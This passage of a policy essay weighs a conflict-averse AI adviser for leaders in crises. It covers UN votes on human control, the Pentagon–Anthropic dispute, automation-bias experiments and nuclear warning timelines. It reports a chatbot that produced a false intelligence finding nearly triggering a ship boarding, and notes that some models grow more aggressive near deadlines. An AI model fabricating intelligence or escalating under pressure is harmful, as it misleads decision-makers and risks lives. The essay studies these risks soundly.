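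RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the reasons they gave. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems. They were right about the wording, since the only opportunities the Assembly mentions concern disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems too, and to allow for differences in how states run their nuclear forces and how much they disclose.

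These votes are poor evidence that any government wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, France and Britain voted against a resolution that quotes their own promises of human control. The RSIS analysts think the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid a text that could create expectations about their conduct even without legal force.

Votes on military AI in general show the same pattern. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a broader resolution that arranges informal talks in Geneva. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. The United States explained that the resolution risked leading to a global regime meant to impose "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

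Talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on such rules. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

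On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called at a UN conference for nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### What the promises leave out

The table shows how far each commitment goes. The UN resolution is a demand on the nuclear-armed states rather than a commitment by them.

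| Commitment | What stays with humans | Covers threats? | Covers conventional force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Section 1638 | Nuclear decisions | Not expressly | No |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Unclear | No |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Not expressly | No |
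| Directive 3000.09 | Judgement over force used by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No | Yes |

Almost nothing in the table would apply to the blockade. Even if Westria had made all five commitments, it could let an AI system write the Friday ultimatum, choose the deadline and send it to Estmark without breaking any of them, because the threat concerns ships and not nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 would matter only if the escorts carried weapons that could pick their own targets. Yet the ultimatum might be the decision that starts the war. A government that wanted to adopt the proposal would have to write its own rule about threats, because no agreed rule exists.

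Even where the promises apply, they protect only formal authority. A president who always follows the adviser has kept every one of them.

Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees growing international agreement that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch, but finds no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. Kimball also worries that commanders under pressure will receive a menu of options generated by an algorithm that leaves out more creative human solutions. None of the commitments in the table expressly covers who draws up that menu. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check those tools. Either measure would reveal more about who actually holds authority than another declaration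 would.

### China and Russia

China's leaders have their own reason to insist that a human decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. AI Frontiers points out that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to give up such decisions. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions.

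Outside the nuclear field, the Chinese military wants AI decision-support systems that combine data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, help commanders attack quickly and let Beijing direct operations centrally. This is good evidence that China would accept AI advice under human command. It is little evidence that China would accept a conflict-averse adviser, because China is looking for help with fighting. Procurement notices are also an incomplete guide, since a government could keep its most sensitive projects out of them.

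There is less evidence on Russia, and it is less encouraging. The General Assembly lists promises of human control by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia voted against both resolutions on military AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Russia and the United States spoke against limits on AI in nuclear weapon systems. This does not show that Russia wants to automate its decisions, since its stated objection in the nuclear vote was to the forum and the timing.

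AI Frontiers argues that leaders readily agree that humans should make the decision because they would never have given it up. That seems right, and it makes the human final say the easiest part of the proposal for governments to accept. But the same article says a leader weighing a nuclear strike would be very unlikely to consult an AI system at all. If so, the proposal fails at an earlier step than its critics usually suppose, at least for nuclear decisions. It would be easier to start with a dispute over shipping or gas.

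### The Pentagon and Anthropic

None of these votes was about the direction of an AI system's advice. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic wasn't quite about that either, but it shows how one government reacted when a developer tried to limit a model's military use.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth sent out a memo urging that AI be "widely integrated across the military", according to *AI's inclination to 'go nuclear'*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations that is critical of the Pentagon. He then called on AI companies to supply their technology without restrictions. Any AI adviser would have to fit into this strategy, which emphasized wide and fast adoption.

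Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and gave the company an ultimatum. Anthropic answered that it could not "in good conscience" agree, because some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for threats from foreign entities. Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's model, Claude, and the next day OpenAI, a rival company, was announced as Anthropic's replacement. Reports nonetheless described extensive use of Claude to identify targets in Iran.

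The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

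The assurance Anthropic sought about autonomous weapons was close to a demand for human control over force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already required human judgement, but Anthropic's condition would have gone further, because the directive allows autonomous weapons. The American government was unwilling to let someone else hold it to such a principle, even though it had stated one of its own. It had done much the same at the UN, where it affirmed human control over nuclear use and then opposed a resolution demanding it.

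### Restraint, or an outsider's restraint

The argument that the appeals court accepted applies whether a model leans toward caution or aggression. If Westria bought its adviser from a company in a third country, the company could send out an update during the blockade that made the system more cautious. It might do this out of conviction or because Estmark had threatened its business. Westria would have the same problem if the update made the system more aggressive. A state can reasonably worry about this even if the company has never done such a thing and has promised not to.

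On this view, the government should object less to a disposition it has chosen itself. Westria could write down what it wants from the adviser, for example to look for settlements, turn down unfair ones and never refuse to help plan an operation. It could test the model against that description, run it on its own machines and approve every update. The company would then have little influence over the model in a crisis, though Westria would still have to trust whatever the company had put into the original training.

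There is some reason to think officials would still resist an AI adviser that favours restraint. Hegseth treated some models' refusal to do military work as a matter of ideology. An official who thinks that way might also see a leaning towards settlement as ideological, even in a system that plans every operation it is asked to plan. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's conditions were about what the military could do with Claude, and nobody asked the Pentagon to accept advice against using force.

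A state that is free to choose a conflict-averse AI adviser may also choose a different kind. In Malis's model, leaders generally do not appoint advisers with a dovish bias. The defence ministry that ran the system might have different preferences from the president who ordered it, and the next president could have it changed. Restraint set by an outsider is harder for a government to accept but also harder to remove.

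Choosing an AI adviser's disposition creates another difficulty, because an opponent can draw conclusions from the choice. If Westria's president asks for an adviser that leans towards restraint, Estmark may conclude that the president doesn't want to fight. Estmark would learn little about the president if Westria had bought a standard product that happened to lean that way.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose Estmark thinks the president is equally likely to be resolute, with a 60% chance of fighting over the island, or reluctant, with a 20% chance. The average is 40%, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that reluctant presidents order a restraint-leaning adviser 60% of the time and resolute ones 20% of the time. Once Estmark hears that the president has ordered one, the chance that the president is reluctant rises to 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The chance of a fight,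 before the adviser has given any advice at all, falls to

0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.

That is still above the 25% needed to deter a landing, but only slightly. Deterrence now fails if the president follows the advice more than about 17% of the time, compared with 37.5% in the original example. A president could avoid giving this signal by acquiring the adviser in secret. A more durable solution might be to make it standard equipment that every president inherits, so that having one is not evidence about the person in office.

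### What officers trust

Officers would run such a system and brief leaders on what it recommended, so their trust matters too. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment. In this method, people judge a series of profiles whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

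Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an equally matched enemy. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, who regulated it, the civilians killed and the soldiers saved. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

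| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties | Lowest casualties | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Human and machine share control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

The officers clearly preferred to keep a human involved, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". They also trusted a system less if a human had to operate it manually. But autonomy affected their trust much less than the harm a system did. Fully autonomous systems had an average trust score of 0.59, slightly above neutral, compared with 0.68 for shared control. Whether China, Russia or an American ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is a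 little surprising because officials often justify military AI by pointing to rivals.

The result on regulation seems at odds with the government's own conduct. These officers trusted AI more when international rules governed it, and about equally when American rules did. Several said that oversight helped ensure compliance with the law or that its absence lowered their trust. The finding suggests that outside rules need not make a system unacceptable to the people who would use it. It does not mean the officers would have sided with Anthropic, because they were not judging limits set by a private company.

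The experiment is incomplete as evidence about advisers. Lushenko presents it as a study of trust in strategic deliberations, but the officers read about a technology used on the battlefield, with casualties and a mission. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably carry over to strategy, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. No feature described whether a system's advice leaned toward caution or aggression. A version that compared a cautious adviser, an aggressive one and one with no known slant would bear directly on the proposal. The officers also answered at leisure, without the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

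### What the public will support

Voters could punish a leader for using an AI adviser, but current opinion doesn't look like much of an obstacle. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about three lethal and three non-lethal uses of military AI. In each group, the AI supported a decision in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted alone in the third.

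Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the work. Lethal force with no human control had the least support in all nine countries. An adviser that leaves the decision to a president is near the other end of the range, so keeping the final say with the president would probably help a government defend the system in public.

People who expected AI to bring benefits were the most supportive of its military use, and this mattered more than their views on foreign policy. Hawkish people were also more supportive, as were people in Europe who distrusted Russia. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive too, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less so. Perhaps these people thought it would be too dangerous for their country to go without it.

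These last results give advocates of the proposal reason for caution. If hawkish or fearful voters support military AI because they want a stronger military, an adviser that argues for restraint may disappoint them. The survey asked about uses of AI, not the content of its advice, so it cannot show whether they would still support an AI that gave such advice.

### Deterrence advocates who want the analysis

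Some of the strongest supporters of nuclear deterrence are open to AI advice. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) thinks AI could help people to "understand escalation pathways", or how one step in a conflict might lead to another, but that responsible actors cannot let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's imagined commander likewise takes advice from AI but makes the decision personally.

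Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in Pearls and Irritations that even the belief that a state is building AI into its nuclear command would be destabilising. This concern also applies to an AI that only advises, if rivals cannot tell it apart from one that decides.

Peters's position still helps the proposal because it shows that a government can want AI involved in its decisions without doubting deterrence. But the position supports using AI for analysis, and a forecast of how Estmark would respond to a convoy is as useful to a president who wants to send one as to one who doesn't. A ministry that held this view could buy a conflict-averse adviser, keep the forecasts and switch off the recommendations. The president would then get estimates of what each option might lead to, but a human would have to think of the private offer.

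## Automation bias and the opposite error, ignoring the machine

The proposal needs a leader who listens to the adviser without approving whatever it recommends. Experiments on how people use machine advice give some idea of how likely that is.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error: acting on a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing what the system did not flag (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's sound advice in favour of one's own judgement.

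These errors can look odd when the adviser leans towards restraint. Suppose boats are approaching Westria's island. If the adviser misidentifies them as fishing boats and the president holds fire while marines come ashore, that is an error of commission, even though the president did nothing. If Estmark's landing ships left port two days ago and nobody noticed because the adviser never reported it, that is an error of omission. The president's right to overrule the adviser doesn't help in that case, because there was no advice to overrule. If the adviser correctly identifies the approaching boats as fishing boats but the president has them sunk, that is algorithm aversion.

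Both over-trust and distrust of machines have contributed to disasters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, and three people died. The organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings made the accidents more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This second error is more worrying for the proposal because the machine had information that should have prevented an attack.

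The way people assign blame could make a leader more or less willing to follow the adviser. People generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, which might make "hold" an easy recommendation to accept. But research cited in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) suggests that people blame robots more than humans for harmful inaction. People also lose trust in a usually reliable system once they have seen it fail. A president might therefore accept the adviser's restraint without much thought until it missed one attack, and then stop listening to it.

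### Experiments with aircraft and targets

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from details of its shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

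Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Their reliance on AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of it increased. People with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among those who know a little. However, half of the AI's suggestions were correct, so the people who switched most did not necessarily make the most errors.

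Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Presidents have no such practice score for nuclear crises, so their confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to overrule the adviser.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for other differences.

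The cadets also rightly paid attention to how well the source had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. The young members of the public hardly responded to the information about testing.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials (44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public), which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the study counts 1,592 trials, about as many as there would be without that limit. If 702 people each did five easy rounds and had AI advice in about 45% of them, they would have completed roughly 1,580 trials with advice.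 The count therefore seems to include trials in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer, so participants who sensibly kept that answer would be counted as having rejected the advice.

The finding about wrong advice is more secure. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, so wrong advice probably contradicted a correct first answer more often among the cadets, yet they still followed it less. Their training may not explain the difference, because the public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove training was the cause.

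Serving soldiers were more sceptical of AI in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), discussing what appears to be the same work, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap.

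In that experiment, distrust of the machine led to fewer strikes because the machine was proposing targets. With a conflict-averse adviser, the same distrust could lead to more strikes. If soldiers discount all advice from machines, they will discount advice to hold fire. But if they were mainly reluctant to kill civilians on a machine's recommendation, they might readily accept that advice. An experiment in which the system sometimes advised against a strike could distinguish between these explanations. The result also compares trust in AI with trust in human officers, so soldiers could still trust both too much.

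*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that neither correct nor incorrect advice made a statistically significant difference to officer cadets' decisions. In the experiment, 81 Australian cadets watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI system might add, such as one marking an object as a weapon, and some of the labels were wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The cadets could also see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, which made the labels easy to ignore.

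### Advice about a moral choice

*Robots in the moral loop* studied a decision that nobody could check by observation. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that was either a humanoid robot or a human. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war, trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Each cadet chose first without advice, then after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and again after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

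After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice: 20 of the 41 advised by the robot (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 advised by the human (47.6%). When the advice reversed, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Some cadets paired with the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot swayed about the same share of cadets as the human did. Officers' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Few cadets said they were simply following the assistant, and most gave moral reasons for their new choice, such as saving the most lives. A president might also give moral reasons and sincerely believe that the machine had not influenced the decision.

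The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds even without it. The cadets also always received the two pieces of advice in the same order. The second was closer to what many cadets had thought at the start, which may be why it moved so many of them back.

### How close these tasks come to a decision to escalate

Identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, and the participant can compare the picture with a guide. Horowitz and Kahn point out that fairly junior personnel do this work, not White House officials. A president deciding whether to send the convoy can't see Estmark's intentions, may never learn whether the other choice would have been better, and has to weigh lives against territory. The president also has hours or days to decide and many people to consult.

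Only some of those differences make the president safer from automation bias. More time and more advisers should help. But the Australian cadets could ignore wrong labels because they could see the scene for themselves, whereas a president sees only what other people and systems report. The moral dilemma is closer to the president's situation, and about half the cadets changed their answers in it, though a classroom exercise with imaginary deaths is still very different from a crisis.

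Some decisions to escalate begin with a question of identification, such as whether a radar contact is a missile or a ship is carrying weapons. The aircraft experiments are most relevant to these cases, though mainly to the officers and analysts who make the identification before a leader hears of it. They are much less relevant to the private offer to share the gas revenue, which depends on what Estmark wants.

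### A Chinese ship and a false report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces planned to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and cancelled the interception.

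Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions.

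The analyst's mistake looks like an ordinary error of commission, but what happened further up is harder to classify. The officers who planned the boarding seem to have trusted a document in a familiar format without realising that AI had produced it. Warning them about automation bias would have helped little if they didn't know AI was involved. A label stating which parts of a report came from AI, and what evidence they rested on, would have given them a reason to check sooner. Schuler notes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

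People caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, so human control worked in this case, though only at the last moment. One case is little evidence of how often such checks succeed.

An adviser that leans towards restraint might not get even that late check. Preparing to board a foreign ship involves many people and obvious risks, so somebody has a reason to look at the evidence again. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and described real weapons parts as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and no operation would have prompted a second look. Mistakes are less likely to attract attention when the advice is to do nothing, so a government would have to deliberately check a sample of that advice.

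### Lavender

Human approval can also become a formality when a system produces a very large number of recommendations. Lavender, an Israeli tool that +972 Magazine investigated in April 2024, gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier's blog, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. People approved or rejected each one, but many reportedly took as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

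Others dispute this account. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. According to an article in the legal periodical *JUSTICE*, the Israeli military has procedural safeguards and encourages critical use of such systems.

The disagreement affects what a government should fix. If operators were approving names without thinking, they needed more time, better information or fewer cases. If commanders had set a low threshold, a careful operator could follow the rules exactly and still approve many doubtful targets, and the important human decision would have been the choice of threshold. Westria's government would make a similar decision when it chose how strong the evidence of an attack must be before its adviser stops recommending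 restraint.

The reports about Lavender also seem hard to reconcile with the aversion that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment. This may be because people take more care when researchers are watching, or because reviewing a few cases in a study is very different from reviewing hundreds during a war. The NZ Herald adds that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence had come from human analysts, so those leaders may have had no chance to be averse to the algorithm.

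### When overruling the adviser helps

Whether a leader should overrule the adviser more often depends on which recommendations they overrule. Suppose Westria's warning system produces 100 alerts, of which 95 are false alarms and 5 are real attacks. The adviser recommends holding fire on 93 of the false alarms and 2 of the real attacks, and recommends striking on the other 5. A president who always follows the adviser will order 2 wrongful strikes and fail to respond to 2 real attacks.

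Suppose the president, to avoid being a rubber stamp, overrules a random tenth of the 95 "hold" recommendations. On average, that adds 9.3 wrongful strikes and prevents only 0.2 missed attacks. The table compares this policy with two others. In every row, the president still follows all advice to strike.

| What the president does with "hold" advice | Wrongful strikes | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
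| Always follows it | 2 | 2 |
| Overrules a random tenth | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| Overrules it in half of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms | 2.9 | 1 |
| Always overrules it | 95 | 0 |

Human control of this kind helps only if the president's overrides are better than chance, and in this example they must be much better. If the president overrules "hold" with probability *r* when the attack is real and *f* when it is false, the overrides prevent 2*r* missed attacks and add 93*f* wrongful strikes. If both errors are equally bad, the overrides do more good than harm only when *r* is more than 46.5 times *f*. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful strike, *r* must be more than 4.65 times *f*. If a missed attack is more than 46.5 times as bad, even random overrides help, but striking at every alert would be better still, and the president would have no use for a conflict-averse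 adviser.

To do that well, the president needs information that the adviser lacks or has misjudged. A call to Estmark's president or a report from a pilot who can see the boats might supply it, but a vague feeling that it is time to show independence would not.

The president's attention is also more useful on recommendations to strike than on recommendations to hold. The adviser is wrong in 2 of its 5 recommendations to strike (40%), but only 2 of its 95 recommendations to hold (about 2%), and checking 5 is far less work than checking 95. This favours a rule that people must verify the evidence independently before any strike, whatever the adviser recommends, provided there is time.

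A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Westria's president would see about 47 correct "hold" recommendations from the adviser for every wrong one, and might well have stopped checking them by the time the wrong one came.

That peacetime record could also lead the president to trust the adviser far too much in a war. Suppose half of the next 100 alerts are real and the adviser's error rates stay the same. It would then recommend holding on 20 of the 50 real attacks and about 49 of the 50 false alarms, so 29% of its "hold" advice would be wrong.

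### Training

CSET recommends thorough training for people who operate decision-support systems, qualifying exams for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of units that use the systems. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they don't show that it caused the cadets' lower error rate. Horowitz and Kahn's results give a reason to avoid very short courses. If reliance on AI peaks among people who know a little about it, an afternoon's briefing could make a minister more trusting but no better at spotting errors. But their survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how one person's reliance changes as they learn more.

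Presidents are unlikely to take an exam, but they could take part in exercises in which the adviser is sometimes wrong. In some, it could wrongly recommend holding back when the attack in the scenario is real. In others, it could correctly advise against a strike that everyone else in the room wants. Exercises with only one kind of error might teach leaders to trust the adviser less, or more, in every situation.

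### Recording a judgement first

A leader could write down a provisional decision before seeing the adviser's recommendation, but the experiments offer little evidence that this works. Participants in the aircraft studies and the moral dilemma all answered before receiving advice, and many still changed their answers. None of these studies included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced the machine's influence. Answering first might also make people stick with a mistaken answer.

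The practice would still be useful because, after thirty exercises, the president's staff could count how often the adviser had changed the president's mind and how often the change was for the better. The government would have to guard this record closely to protect its credibility, because the record would show how often the president follows advice for restraint, which is what Estmark most wants to know.

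### Showing uncertainty and reasons

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. That is promising for an adviser whose sound warnings people might ignore. But an explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that get people to check the output themselves.

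General warnings seem less useful, because a warning that applies equally to every recommendation doesn't help a person tell the good ones from the bad. Dobos and colleagues told their cadets in advance that the labels might be wrong, and think this may be one reason the cadets ignored the correct labels too.

A probability estimate for each case would be more informative. "Hold, with a 2% chance that this attack is real" and "hold, with a 40% chance" recommend the same action, but the second should prompt the president to look for more evidence. The estimates would have to be accurate, and in the example they would have to change as the crisis changed. Lavender's percentage scores also show that people can use a number without thinking about it, since commanders can set a cut-off and treat everything above it alike.

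### A second adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* provides the strongest evidence that a second opinion can undo the influence of a first. Nearly all the cadets who had followed the first piece of advice changed their minds again when they heard the opposite. But this also suggests that whoever speaks last may have too much influence. The study recommends presenting competing values together, which for a president would mean seeing both recommendations at once.

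A second adviser can also show a leader which alerts to examine. Suppose Westria adds another system with the same error rates, and the two err independently. On average, the 100 alerts divide as follows.

| Advice from the two systems | Alerts | Real attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both recommend holding | 91.8 | 0.8 |
| They disagree | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Both recommend striking | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The president could follow the advisers whenever they agree and investigate only the six or so alerts on which they differ. If the investigations always reached the right answer, missed attacks would fall from 2 to 0.8, and wrongful strikes from 2 to almost none. Investigating the disputed alerts would be much better than overruling a random tenth of the advice, because more than a third of those alerts are real attacks.

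A second adviser is useful only if it is independent of the first. If both systems run on the same model, learned from similar data or read the same faulty report, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would add only false reassurance. Two chatbots given the Chinese ship's manifest might both have found weapons parts in it. Officials stopped that operation by going back to the underlying intelligence, so a second adviser should have its own sources, and preferably human analysts who have not seen the first adviser's answer. Officials also need time to investigate a disagreement, and they have far less of it with an approaching missile than with a cargo ship.

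## Deciding under time pressure

The time a leader has to question an adviser depends on the kind of crisis. In October 1962, President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba six days before he announced a naval blockade. He and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes on the first day, but they had time over the following days to work out a milder response. A president warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide.

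In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) treat nuclear decisions that allow hours or days as a different problem from those that allow only minutes. They think an American president is most likely to face the first kind, after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The second kind would follow a massive attack on American nuclear forces, which is the least likely case they consider but the most dangerous.

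The blockade is closer to the Cuban missile crisis. The island has three weeks of food, so Westria's president has time to make a private offer and to get a second opinion on it. Only an ultimatum from Westria itself would create a Friday deadline. Some models become far more aggressive as a deadline approaches, so the adviser can help most before the president announces one, by arguing for a later date or for no deadline.

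### The minutes after a missile warning

A land-based ballistic missile can arrive in 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one in 15, according to a Princeton Alumni Weekly interview with Bruce Blair, a nuclear-weapons expert and former launch officer. Blair told the NZ Herald that if North Korea launched a missile, American satellites would detect the rocket's heat within one minute and radars in Alaska would pick it up within a few minutes.

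Analysts then have to judge whether the signal is real and whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, must both confirm the signal. If the threat still looks serious, officers call a conference, which the president joins only in the gravest cases.

Declassified records give some idea of how long it takes to assess a missile warning. One March evening during the Cold War, the Soviet Union fired two missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A threat conference began at 21:32 and ended five minutes later, once officers knew that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. In November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching.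 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, according to another National Security Archive page. Software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display.

Launching also takes time. A 1975 report described by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. These figures give a rough breakdown of the available time, in minutes.

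| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Satellite detection | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment, as in 1979 | −8 | −8 |
| Conference, as on the March evening | −5 | −5 |
| Transmission, launch and climb | −7 | −7 |
| Left for the president | 9 | −6 |

Some of these steps overlap in practice, and the figures come from different decades, but nine minutes is close to two published estimates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the president would have at most twelve minutes, and Blair, in The Japan Times (2017), estimates at most ten. But Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". If the attacking missile came from a submarine, the president could not launch the threatened missiles in time unless officers shortened or skipped a step.

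Suppose that explaining the options takes three minutes, issuing the order takes one minute, and each question to an adviser takes one minute. A president with nine minutes would have time for five questions, while one with Lewis's three minutes would have time for none.

The deadline applies only to launching the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always wait, and that American submarines on patrol would survive the attack. A Carter-era critique similarly argued that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A conflict-averse adviser might help the president most by pointing out that the submarines will still be able to respond an hour later.

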